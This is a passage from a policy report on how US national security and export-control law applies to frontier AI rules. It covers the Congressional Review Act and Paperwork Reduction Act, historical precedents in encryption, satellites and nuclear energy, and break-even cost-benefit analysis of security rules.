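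The CRA also imposes a 60-day wait before a "major" rule takes effect. OIRA's Administrator decides which rules are major, so an agency that avoided OIRA's ordinary review would still need the office to make that decision. The President can waive the wait by executive order if the rule is necessary for national security, and an agency can avoid it by claiming good cause. Congress can still disapprove the rule later in either case. GAO (2026) found that 119 of the 462 major rules issued under President Biden had effective dates inconsistent with the required wait.

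The CRA is a poor substitute for Circular A-4. An agency must give GAO a copy of any cost-benefit analysis it has made, but the CRA doesn't require it to make one. A President who supports a rule can also veto a resolution disapproving it. Agencies are therefore at risk mainly after an election, when a new President and Congress can overturn rules from the previous administration's last months. An AI safety rule issued in a hurry during those months would be vulnerable. If it were overturned, the CRA's ban on similar rules could leave the agency worse off than if it had waited.

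### The press release that counted as a rule

The CRA can cover announcements that an agency doesn't regard as rules. In November 2025, Warren asked GAO about the press release in which Commerce said it would repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. In decision B-337935, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026), GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule and that Commerce should have sent it to Congress.

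Commerce had argued that the press release only announced the start of a process. It cited *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, treated an agency's action as final only if it completed the agency's decision-making and had legal consequences. GAO agreed that the planned repeal wasn't final, since Commerce hadn't yet taken the steps needed to carry it out. But Commerce had already told its staff not to enforce the rule, and that instruction wasn't provisional, since Commerce hadn't issued it as a draft or asked for comments. GAO added that the *Soundboard* test determines when a company can sue, not what Congress is entitled to review.

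Commerce also called the policy ordinary enforcement discretion, and cited decisions in which GAO had found such policies exempt. One concerned a Justice Department memo on prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally. GAO replied that illegal entry was an offence before and after that memo, so nobody's legal duties had changed. Commerce, by contrast, had suspended licensing and reporting duties for every exporter, along with licence exceptions that some of them could have used. GAO found the policy closer to a press statement in which the National Credit Union Administration had told certain credit unions to stop reporting their income from overdraft fees. It also quoted Commerce's prediction that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

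GAO's reasoning is convincing, because otherwise an agency could in effect repeal any rule by press release and keep the matter from Congress. But GAO can't order an agency to comply, and most courts have read the CRA's bar on judicial review as preventing companies from suing over an agency's failure to submit a rule. The law firm Pillsbury reported that BIS hadn't sent the press release to Congress or indicated whether it would. Warren had GAO's decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18. When an agency doesn't submit a rule, the Senate has treated that step as starting the period for a disapproval resolution, but President Trump could have vetoed any resolution Congress passed. In its July rule on the Emirates, BIS repeated that it was enforcing the worldwide chip requirement only for certain destinations and companies.

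The decision mattered more to exporters. Pillsbury warned that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. A later administration could in theory penalize a company that had relied on the press release.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule also restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the repeal removed the export classification for model weights. Commerce can therefore no longer revive the licence requirement for weights just by changing its enforcement policy.

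### Why a letter to one company may escape the CRA

The CRA exempts rules of "particular applicability". GAO defines these as rules that address an identified entity, concern what that entity may do, and take its specific facts and circumstances into account. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic appears to fit this definition because it dealt with the risks of two of the company's models. Commerce therefore probably did not have to notify Congress before sending the letter, which took both models offline worldwide, although it did have to notify Congress before ending enforcement of a rule it had never enforced.

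Identical letters to every leading developer would be harder to exempt because, although each would name its recipient, BIS would be applying a common standard without considering each company's circumstances. Congress might also disagree with GAO about whether the Congressional Review Act covers a letter. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) reports that Congress historically deferred to GAO on such questions but has recently used the act despite a contrary GAO opinion.

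### OIRA's power over forms

For a reporting rule, the Paperwork Reduction Act is probably the most important remaining check inside the executive branch, because the agency must still go to OIRA. An agency needs OIRA's approval before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies, or requires them to keep records. The agency normally takes public comments on the form for 60 days, and OIRA then has up to 60 days to decide whether the agency needs the information and can use it. Approval lasts at most three years. An agency can run much of this procedure alongside an ordinary rulemaking, but if it has skipped the rulemaking steps, getting the form approved could take longer than issuing the rule.

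The threshold of ten matters for frontier AI because BIS estimated in 2024 that no more than 15 companies would have to report. OMB's regulations make it difficult for an agency to avoid clearance by questioning only nine developers. They treat any reporting duty in a general rule as involving at least ten people, and presume the same of questions sent to all or most of an industry. Questions to two or three developers out of a dozen would probably still fall outside the act.

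The security exemption covers intelligence activities, but not everything with a national security purpose. It might cover an NSA inquiry into how a foreign laboratory copied a model, but probably not a standard questionnaire that Commerce sent to American developers every quarter. In an emergency, OIRA can let an agency skip the usual steps for up to 180 days.

Companies can enforce the Paperwork Reduction Act in a way they can't enforce Executive Order 12866. If a form lacks a valid OMB control number, the government can't penalise anyone for failing to fill it in, and a company can raise that defence at any stage of a case.

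But the act deals with information, and many of the costs of an AI rule come from other requirements. A rule that only ordered developers to run tests, without asking for records or results, wouldn't need clearance. In the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made it easier to sell certain chips to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) predicted 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work. At BIS's rate of 29.7 minutes per application, 100 applications would take 49.5 hours. Neither total reflects the value of the trade, and the same was true of the estimates in BIS's earlier export rules. BIS exempted the 2026 rule from the ten-for-one order, saying that the rule's main direct benefit was better national security.

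### Two analyses that fall away

The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires an agency to study a rule's effects on small businesses and consider ways to reduce them, but only when a law requires the agency to publish a proposed rule. An agency that validly used the APA foreign affairs exemption would therefore not have to do this study, just as BIS does not have to under ECRA.

Little would be lost for frontier AI. Few small companies can afford to train frontier models, and since *Mid-Tex Electric Cooperative v. FERC* (1985) courts have generally applied the Regulatory Flexibility Act only to businesses that a rule regulates directly. The act wouldn't cover a small software company that built its product on a restricted model, even if the restriction hurt it badly.

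The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 requires analysis closer to that in Circular A-4. If a rule would make companies, or state, local and tribal governments, spend more than $100 million in one year, adjusted for inflation to roughly $190 million today, the agency must assess its costs and benefits. It must also consider alternatives and normally choose the cheapest or least burdensome one that achieves the rule's aim. The act itself exempts any regulation that is "necessary for the national security". It also covers only rules for which the agency published a proposal, so an agency that skipped public comment would avoid these requirements too. An agency that ignored the act without a valid exemption would risk little, because a court can order it to write the missing assessment but can't strike down the rule for lacking one.

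### What ECRA tells Commerce to consider

ECRA itself imposes some economic and interagency duties. Its statement of policy allows export controls only after the government has fully considered their effect on the American economy. The process for identifying emerging technologies under section 4817 must also consider how far foreign countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread.

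Those three questions cover much of a cost-benefit analysis. The state of foreign development helps set the baseline, the effect on American developers is a cost, and slower spread of the technology abroad is the benefit. But ECRA doesn't require dollar figures or a comparison with other policies, and an exporter can't sue under the APA if the agency answers the questions carelessly.

Other departments can object to Commerce's plans, though they don't always have the information they need. GAO recommended that Commerce give the departments reviewing licence applications access to all relevant information and consult them before changing a licence's conditions, and Commerce agreed. The White House may also take charge of major rules itself. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the November rule as "written by and at the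 direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The White House can therefore examine an export rule closely even without OIRA review, but security officials are less likely than OIRA's staff to ask whether a cheaper rule would work as well.

Members of Congress can also demand explanations afterwards. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) announced in July that Warren had used a statutory power to seek information about how chip controls on China are enforced.

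### Claims that survive in court

Because ECRA bars ordinary APA lawsuits, a company fighting an export rule or an is-informed letter needs a different kind of claim.

Constitutional claims are the safest to bring. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a CIA employee sued after the agency dismissed him because he was gay. The Supreme Court held that judges couldn't review the dismissal under the APA, but it let his constitutional claims proceed because Congress hadn't clearly barred them. An AI developer could argue that an export order violated its freedom of speech or denied it due process, meaning a fair chance to respond.

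In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a due process claim succeeded even though the statute barred review of the President's decision. President Obama had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The appeals court in Washington ruled that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it. Anthropic had a comparable complaint in June, since Lutnick's letter offered no hearing. But the court in *Ralls* didn't decide that the President was wrong about the danger, so a developer that won on this ground might get a better explanation but remain under the same restriction. The government would also argue that nobody has a constitutional right to export, whereas Ralls already owned the projects it had to sell.

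In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that an official who exceeds a statute doesn't automatically violate the Constitution. A company without a constitutional claim has to show that the agency acted wholly outside its powers, which is known as an *ultra vires* claim. The model for such claims is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), in which a labour board put professional employees in a bargaining unit with other workers without holding the vote that the statute required.

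In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited claims that an agency exceeded its powers to cases where the agency went entirely beyond them and violated a specific statutory prohibition. A plausible argument that the agency misread its statute isn't enough. FedEx lost such a claim in *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022). It had argued that Commerce couldn't penalise a carrier for helping to break the export rules unless the carrier knew it was doing so. The appeals court considered the claim despite ECRA's bar on APA cases, but ruled for Commerce because the department's reading of the statute wasn't clearly outside its powers.

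That is a discouraging precedent for Legion LegalTech's suit over remote use of Anthropic's models, since ECRA doesn't specifically forbid Commerce from treating such use as an export. ECRA does require a public process for emerging technologies, which is a clearer statutory duty for a challenger to cite.

A developer could also disobey the restriction and challenge it as a defence to penalties. But ECRA allows criminal fines of up to $1 million for wilful violations and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would take that risk.

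The table compares the two kinds of export control with a domestic testing or reporting rule that is made under an ordinary statute and validly exempt from public comment.

| Check | General domestic rule | Export-control rule | Is-informed letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress under the CRA | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| OIRA clearance of forms | If it requires reports or records | If it requires reports or records | Usually not |
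| Small-business analysis | No | No | No |
| Unfunded mandates assessment | No | No | No |
| ECRA's economic and interagency duties | No | Yes, but hard to enforce | Disputed for emerging technologies |
| Ordinary APA lawsuit | Yes | No | No |
| Constitutional claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claim that the agency exceeded its powers | Yes, under the APA | Yes, but rarely succeeds | Yes, but rarely succeeds |

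## How did earlier technologies fare under national security rules?

The US government has put civilian technologies under national security rules before. Encryption software and commercial satellites spent years on the US Munitions List, although businesses bought them for ordinary purposes. Nuclear energy began as a government secret, and Congress later passed a law letting private companies use it under licence.

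### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, so until 1983 every export of an encryption product needed an individual license from the State Department. The legal basis was the Arms Export Control Act, which lets the President decide what counts as a defense article. No law restricted the sale of encryption inside the United States.

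*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a National Research Council expert committee, explains that the munitions list gave officials much more freedom than civilian export controls did. The State Department, which ran the munitions list, had no deadline for deciding on applications. It could refuse them on general grounds of national interest, without considering whether foreign companies sold the same product, and applicants couldn't appeal to a judge. The Commerce Department, which ran the civilian controls, had to decide within 120 days and could refuse a licence only on specific grounds.

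From 1992, Commerce handled mass-market software with keys no longer than 40 bits. The committee found no specific analytical basis for that limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. State described the technical conditions in a newsletter and could change them without public comment. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days, using one $83,000 graphics computer that could have tried every possible key in 15 days. There are 65,536 times as many possible 56-bit keys, so the same machine would have needed about 2,700 years to try them all.

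The export limit was meant to help American intelligence, but it also weakened the encryption in products Americans used, which made American businesses easier to spy on. Netscape sold boxed copies of its web browser with strong encryption, but gave the downloadable version only 40-bit encryption because people abroad could download it too. Far more Americans used the download. Anthropic had similar difficulty separating foreign users from American ones in June 2026. Other software companies sold a single weak version everywhere because supporting two was expensive, and small firms without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out.

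### Two rules on the same day

In November 1996, President Clinton ordered all encryption products except military ones moved to the Commerce list. The Departments of State and Commerce published companion rules on December 30. State claimed in *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) that its rule involved a foreign affairs function and was therefore "excluded from the procedures of Executive Order 12866". Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) classified its rule as significant in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), and OIRA reviewed it.

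The difference fits the order's trade exception. It also shows that the exclusion mattered little, because State's one-page rule only removed items from a list, while Commerce's rule contained the new licensing conditions that companies had to meet.

Commerce used the APA foreign affairs exemption to skip public comment before its rule took effect. It also prepared a cost-benefit analysis, which GAO's *Bureau of Export Administration* (1997) summarises. Commerce counted $1 million for 13 government staff and $591,850 for industry's paperwork. It did not quantify what companies would spend to develop and market new products, and it described the benefits in words. Yet the government classed the rule as "major", a label that usually means an annual effect of at least $100 million. However, the rule mostly continued or loosened existing controls, so its own effects were smaller than those of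 the whole policy.

The analysis also lacked public evidence on whether buyers could get comparable encryption abroad. An export control achieves little if they can, and the law on civilian exports normally required officials to consider this foreign availability. In *Executive Order 13026*, President Clinton determined that encryption exports could do harm even if comparable foreign products existed. He also determined that the government couldn't disclose the facts about those products, or let a court review them, without revealing classified information. He then exempted encryption from the foreign-availability test.

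Commerce used the new licences to influence what companies built. For two years, a manufacturer could export 56-bit products if it promised to develop "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's knowledge. It had to submit a business plan and show progress every six months to keep its permission. BIS would be offering the same kind of bargain if it waived AI export licences for developers that tested their models. Key recovery, however, never became a standard feature of commercial software, and by 2000 companies could export strong encryption without it.

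The 1996 rule settled one legal question better than Commerce's letter to Anthropic did. Companies had been unsure whether putting software on the internet was an export. Commerce defined exports to include making encryption software available for download abroad, unless the company took precautions such as checking the location of each computer that requested it. Companies could read this definition before they acted, even if they disagreed with it.

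### What the encryption controls cost and achieved

The best-known cost estimates came from industry groups that wanted the controls relaxed.

| Who made the estimate | What it covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a survey by the National Computer Security Association | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Company revenue at risk | $6–9 billion |
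| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Sales of encryption products at risk in 2000 | $3–6 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Sales of associated computer systems at risk in 2000 | $30–60 billion |

The last estimate became a newspaper headline. *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (DRG, 1996) is a repost of the item, which named IBM and AT&T among the 13 companies behind the study. The National Research Council committee collected all these figures and concluded that the size of the affected market was uncertain by a factor of more than 100.

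Part of the difficulty was deciding what counted as a lost sale. A foreign customer might never invite an American company to bid, whether because of the export rules or the price. If a customer rejected an office program because its encryption was weak, the seller lost the price of the whole program, even though encryption was a minor feature.

Even an accurate figure for lost sales would overstate the loss to the country, because engineers who can't export one product can make another. Elwell's *Export Controls* (2000), a study for Congress, suggested that the economy loses 5 to 35 percent of the value of lost sales. On that basis, $60 billion in lost sales would mean a national loss of $3 billion to $21 billion. The $60 billion figure also looks high, since Elwell cites a 1995 study that put the most probable lost sales from US export controls at $21 billion to $27 billion.

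The controls probably did slow the spread of encryption, as intended. The committee reasoned that American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and that few foreign companies built encryption into general software. But major powers designed their own encryption, so the controls did little to expose the most capable foreign governments. Few Americans used encryption either, which suggests that slow uptake abroad was partly due to other causes, such as lack of interest. This comparison is imperfect because the controls had weakened American products too.

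### Bernstein, Junger and the relaxation of 2000

Two academics challenged the controls in court. Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, first sued the State Department. As Mark and Scher recount, he argued that the rules stopped him from teaching his method or presenting it at conferences. A district judge ruled for him in December 1996, but Clinton had just moved encryption controls to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge new rules. An appeals panel also ruled for him in 1999, in the opinion that the court later withdrew.

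Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code but needed a licence for the electronic version. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit accepted that his code was speech, but sent the case back to the trial judge because Commerce had changed its rules. Junger did not obtain a final judgment that ended the controls.

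Commerce itself ended most of the encryption export controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's January 2000 rule, *Revisions to Encryption Items*, let companies export encryption of any strength to private buyers after a technical review, and sell retail products to foreign governments too. Programmers who published open-source code only had to notify Commerce, which they could do by email. Other sales to governments still needed a licence, and the restrictions on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained. Commerce classified the rule as significant, so it was subject to OIRA review, as the 1996 controls had been.

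Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, report that industry saw the new export rules as a victory. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) reports that privacy groups still worried about government surveillance. The lawsuits probably put some pressure on the government, but Congress was also considering bills to loosen the controls, and American companies feared that the European Union would free its own encryption trade first. It is hard to say which of these mattered most.

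### Commercial satellites

Commercial satellites carry television and telephone calls, but the rockets that launch them are similar to missiles. Clinton moved control of satellite exports from State to Commerce in March 1996, mainly for commercial reasons. Two years later it emerged that two American companies, Loral and Hughes, might have given China unauthorised help in analysing a failed launch. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* cites these revelations as part of the reason Congress reversed the move in the defense act of October 1998. State regained control in March 1999.

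The 1998 act required munitions controls on all satellites and took away the President's power to change their status, according to a State Department notice reproduced in *ITAR Amendment* (Cowing, 2013). An agency cost-benefit analysis could therefore have described the consequences of moving satellites to the munitions list but not prevented the move. More than ten years later, in the defense act for 2010, Congress told the Defense and State departments to assess the risks of taking satellites off the list.

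American satellite manufacturers lost market share, but estimates of the loss vary widely. They won 75 percent of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999 and 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000, according to a column in the trade magazine Via Satellite (2000). Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) cites Satellite Industry Association figures of 61 percent for 2000 and 41 percent for 2005. Breaking Defense, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, reports a fall from about 70 percent to less than 30 percent by 2008. The two figures for 2000 probably differ because one counts new contracts and the other measures revenue, which comes partly from older contracts and so responds to a policy more slowly. Seven months is also a short period in a market where buyers order at most a few dozen large satellites a year.

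The cause was also in dispute. The State Department blamed stronger foreign competition and technical faults in American satellites as well as regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. Worldwide revenue from making satellites also fell, from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999.

The best evidence against the controls comes from Alcatel, a French competitor. In the early 2000s, it announced that it would build a satellite without parts covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for items on the munitions list. The Space Review reports that Alcatel's market share rose from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004. Some customers may have chosen Alcatel for other reasons, but the company probably would not have redesigned its satellites and advertised them as "ITAR-free"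 unless buyers cared.

Estimates of the money lost depend on who made them. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, put the loss at $20.8 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*. That is about $1.9 billion a year. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* cites a study in which companies reported $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or about $600 million a year. That study counted only losses that companies traced to licensing problems, so it would have missed customers who never asked for a bid. The association's own job figures also differ: it reported a loss of 27,893 jobs a year in one publication and about 9,000 "direct" jobs in another, presumably because the larger number includes suppliers.

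Nobody has a comparable figure for the benefit. The controls probably reduced the help that American engineers gave to Chinese rocket programmes, but outsiders can't observe how good Chinese missiles would have become without the controls. Some effects also worked against their purpose. Alcatel's new satellites could fly on Chinese rockets without American permission. The Clinton administration had been offering China commercial space cooperation in return for tighter controls on Chinese missile exports, and that offer became less credible when Congress made the cooperation harder.

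The strict rules for satellites lasted 15 years. SatNews' *Aerospace Industries Association (AIA)… Bye, Bye, Inflexibility??* (2012) reported that the defense act for 2013 would return authority over satellites to the President. SatNews later reported that on May 13, 2014, the State and Commerce Departments published the rules that moved most commercial, scientific and civil satellites back to the Commerce list. Encryption had taken just over three years to go from the munitions list to nearly free export, partly because the President could change that policy without Congress.

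### Nuclear energy and a law of its own

Scientists began keeping nuclear research secret before any statute required it. Mark and Scher describe how Leo Szilard and other physicists withheld papers from 1940 onwards for fear of helping Nazi Germany. One of those papers indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained enough of. Germany's project had other weaknesses, so withholding the paper may not have been decisive. But this is a rare case in which historians can identify a mistake that went uncorrected because of secrecy.

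The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned wartime secrecy into permanent law. Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, gave the government ownership of all fissile material and the plants that made it, and restricted information about atomic weapons and energy even if a private person had discovered it. The act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain had built its own by 1952.

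The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and operate reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. A company needed a construction permit to build a plant and an operating licence to run it. The commission had to find that the plant would adequately protect public health and safety. Anyone whose interests a licence affected could ask for a hearing and then go to court. Congress applied the Administrative Procedure Act to the commission's decisions. For cases involving secret information, it told the commission to create parallel procedures that impaired people's rights as little as possible.

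The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 predates OIRA, which was created in 1980, but it is an example of Congress openly limiting cost-benefit reasoning. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. It may consider cost when it demands safety beyond that level. An agency that avoided analysis of an AI rule by calling it a foreign affairs measure would reach a similar result without Congress having chosen it.

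The licensing system had serious faults. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it until Congress split those jobs in 1974. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Reactors also became very expensive, and people still argue about how much safety rules, poor management and high interest rates each contributed.

Mark and Scher count nine states with nuclear weapons and know of no widely publicised report that a non-state group has any. Controlling enriched uranium and plutonium probably did more to limit their spread than keeping research papers secret, since much of the basic science was public before the Second World War.

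### Why a statute written for the danger is different

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 regulates reactors because they are dangerous, so it covers even an Ohio plant that sells power only within Ohio. Export controls also changed the encryption that Americans used, but only as a side effect. A government that wanted safer AI models at home could not count on export controls to have a similar side effect.

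A law written for one danger can also define the question officials must decide. The nuclear commission had to decide whether a plant was safe enough. The State Department's licensing officers, by contrast, had to decide whether an encryption export served the national interest, a question so broad that companies often couldn't predict the answer. One company told the National Research Council committee that it had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software with its foreign offices, although officials had said approval would be routine.

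A vote in Congress doesn't guarantee any of these advantages. Congress voted specifically on satellites in 1998, but it put them under a system designed for weapons and gave officials no way to remove the harmless ones from it. Writing a suitable law also takes time. Eight years passed between the two nuclear acts, and Congress could wait because the government owned all the fissile material then. AI developers already sell their models to the public, so the risks would continue while Congress debated.

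### How far the cases apply to AI

These three cases can't show how often national security rules fail, since they are famous largely because powerful industries fought the rules. In 2000 the Commerce list had about 2,500 entries, and few of them ever caused a public argument. Some of the undisputed controls may have prevented harm with little burden, and others may have been useless without anyone noticing.

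The costs are also better documented than the benefits. Companies had a reason to count lost sales, while the benefits were events that didn't happen, such as a message becoming unreadable to American intelligence or a missile becoming more accurate. The lack of a good estimate for those benefits doesn't mean they were small, but it also doesn't justify assuming they exceeded the costs, as officials did when they kept the evidence about foreign encryption secret.

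AI models resemble encryption more than satellites in how easy they are to steal. A thief can copy a model's weights as easily as any other software, whereas a satellite weighs tonnes and needs a rocket.

The comparison with encryption can also mislead. Encryption companies sold copies of their software to millions of customers, and the mathematics was in published papers. A developer that offers a model only over the internet can guard its weights. Training a frontier model also takes large numbers of advanced chips, which customs officers can stop. In that respect chips are more like enriched uranium than software. But companies buy chips for many harmless purposes, and the government could not simply own them all, as it did with fissile material in 1946.

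## Can national security rules pass a cost-benefit test?

Several agencies have analysed national security rules, although supporters of the national security route often assume that the benefits of such rules can't be analysed and that an analysis would therefore count little except costs. The agencies seldom put a dollar value on the security they hoped to gain, but they estimated costs and considered alternatives. Some also calculated how much security a rule would have to provide to justify its cost.

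### Break-even analysis

That calculation is called break-even analysis. The analyst divides the rule's yearly cost by the loss from one attack to find how much the rule must reduce the yearly probability of an attack for its benefits to equal its costs. The Department of Homeland Security has used this method because terrorist attacks are too rare and varied for past numbers to give a reliable probability. Circular A-4 recommends the same method under the name "threshold" analysis.

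The department used the method in 2007, when it proposed security standards for state driving licences under the REAL ID Act. States would have to check applicants' documents more carefully, which would make it harder for a terrorist to board a plane under a false name. The department estimated the cost at $23.1 billion over ten years, or about $2.3 billion a year. It put the losses from an attack like September 11 at $63.9 billion immediately, or $374.7 billion including longer-run effects.

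Dividing $2.3 billion by the smaller loss gives 3.6 percent, so the standards would break even if they cut the yearly chance of such an attack by 3.6 percentage points, or prevented one attack every 28 years. With the larger loss, they would only have to prevent one about every 164 years. The department didn't have to say how likely an attack was or how many the new licences would stop, so readers had to decide for themselves whether either rate was believable.

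### The same calculation for AI

Suppose a testing rule for frontier AI cost $500 million a year and was meant to prevent a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. At $13 million per life, roughly the value US agencies use, that harm is equivalent to about 77,000 deaths. The rule would break even if it cut the yearly probability of the catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000. Over 20 years, the country would spend $10 billion to lower the probability of the catastrophe by about 1 percentage point.

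How hard it is to cut the risk by 0.05 points depends on how likely the catastrophe would be without the rule, because a rule can't remove more risk than there is.

| Yearly probability without the rule | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.05% | 100% |
| 0.01% | Cannot break even |

Someone who accepts the first row should support the rule if they think the tests would catch at least one in 20 potential catastrophes. Someone who accepts the last row should oppose it even if the tests were perfect, because preventing every catastrophe would be worth only $100 million a year. Informed people hold views across this whole range, and the calculation gives them no reason to change their minds.

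Break-even analysis also doesn't show that the tests would work. They might miss the dangerous ability, or the catastrophe might come from a foreign model the rule didn't cover. And a rule can break even without being the best choice. If a $50 million reporting duty removed most of the same risk, the government should probably prefer it, but a break-even analysis of the testing rule alone wouldn't show that.

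Another weakness is that the agency chooses the size of the loss. If it assumed a $10 trillion catastrophe, a $500 million rule would need to cut the risk by only 0.005 percentage points, and if it assumed human extinction, it could justify almost any expense. An agency could also use the same catastrophe to justify several rules. If a $1 trillion catastrophe had a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, three rules costing $500 million each would have to cut that risk by a total of 0.15 points, which is impossible, even though each rule might look reasonable by itself.

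Officials can use break-even analysis to work out what they would need to believe to support an AI rule, but not to prove that the rule is worthwhile. They can do the analysis without classified evidence or a record of past AI disasters.

### The connected vehicles rule

New cars carry cameras and microphones and exchange data with their manufacturers over the internet. BIS feared that China or Russia could use suppliers under their control to collect that data or to interfere with cars remotely. In January 2025 it issued a final rule banning the import or sale of passenger cars that contain certain communications equipment or driving software from such suppliers. BIS issued the rule under emergency economic powers rather than ECRA, so ECRA's exemption from notice and comment did not apply.

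OIRA designated the rule as significant under section 3(f)(1), the category that requires a full impact analysis. GAO's *Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025) reports that BIS estimated the cost at between $160 million and $250 million a year and warned that American carmakers might become less competitive abroad. BIS described the benefits only in words, including a lower chance of a "catastrophic attack" through stolen data or remote control of vehicles.

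BIS could have gone on to calculate a break-even point from its numbers. If a mass attack on cars would cost $100 billion, the rule would break even by reducing the yearly chance of one by 0.16 to 0.25 percentage points. Its estimates of ordinary economic effects were also very uncertain. Reuters reported that, at the proposal stage, the Commerce Department expected Americans to buy between 1,680 and 25,841 fewer vehicles a year.

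The public process changed the rule. Carmakers told BIS that it had underestimated the work of tracing their suppliers, and BIS agreed. It raised its estimate of each company's initial cost from $30,964–$38,554 to $56,671–$77,055. BIS had also proposed that companies file detailed lists of their hardware and software components. Companies objected that the lists would be burdensome and could expose trade secrets if stolen, so BIS dropped the requirement and let them keep their evidence unless BIS asked to see it. That lowered the top estimate of each company's recurring cost from $80,667 a year to $48,400. BIS also left out heavy vehicles, which it planned to cover in a separate rule.

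BIS also explained why it rejected other suggestions. Some commenters wanted a list of trusted countries, but BIS thought this would prevent it from judging transactions case by case and would need constant updating. It considered relying on company records alone, but decided that it would then discover forbidden parts only after they were in cars on the road, when a recall would probably miss some of them. An AI testing rule would also need to compare options, such as filing results with the government, keeping them available for inspection, or simply promising that the tests were done.

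All this took less than eleven months. BIS asked for early comments on March 1, 2024, and published its proposal on September 26. OIRA received the final draft on December 17, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends ICTS Final Rule for Connected Vehicles to OMB* (2024). BIS announced the rule on January 14, 2025, so the last review took four weeks at most. Some commenters complained that they had too little time to study the costs. BIS acknowledged the short timetable but considered the danger severe. The approaching change of president was probably another reason to hurry.

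BIS published this rule the day after the AI Diffusion Rule, for which it had counted only the extra paperwork. Each rule's legal basis and the White House's expectations seem to explain the difference between the two analyses better than any special difficulty in analysing national security.

The rule took effect in March 2025, but carmakers got longer to change their designs. According to JD Supra's *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech*, the ban on software starts with model year 2027 cars, which normally go on sale during 2026. The ban on hardware starts with model year 2030.

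### The bulk data rule

The Justice Department's rule, published on January 8, 2025, bans or limits the access that American companies can give six countries of concern, including China and Russia, to large collections of Americans' sensitive data, such as genomes, health records and phone locations. The department feared that foreign governments could use the data to blackmail officials, train AI or develop weapons. *Data Security*, the department's page on the programme, describes the restrictions as "what are effectively export controls". Yet the department sent the rule to OIRA, took public comments and wrote a full impact analysis.

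The department estimated the cost at $459 million a year across about 4,500 companies, close to the $500 million in the AI example. It expected a small company to spend around $32,380 a year on compliance and one of the largest about $400,460. It also tried to estimate companies' lost sales, which BIS's paperwork estimates for export controls leave out.

The analysis of benefits was much weaker. GAO's *Department of Justice* (2025) reports that the department called the benefits difficult to quantify but expected them to be substantial. The department still described the potential net benefits as extremely high. It supported this partly by noting that the $459 million cost is about 0.3 percent of the data-processing industry's $176 billion in yearly revenue. That comparison shows only that the industry can afford the rule, and it would be the same for an equally expensive rule with no benefits.

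The department also said it couldn't estimate the rule's indirect costs, but that the benefits would outweigh them anyway. If no plausible cost could have changed that conclusion, the analysis wasn't a test of whether to have the rule. A break-even figure would have been more informative. To justify $459 million a year by preventing harms of $10 billion each, for example, the rule would have to prevent one about every 22 years.

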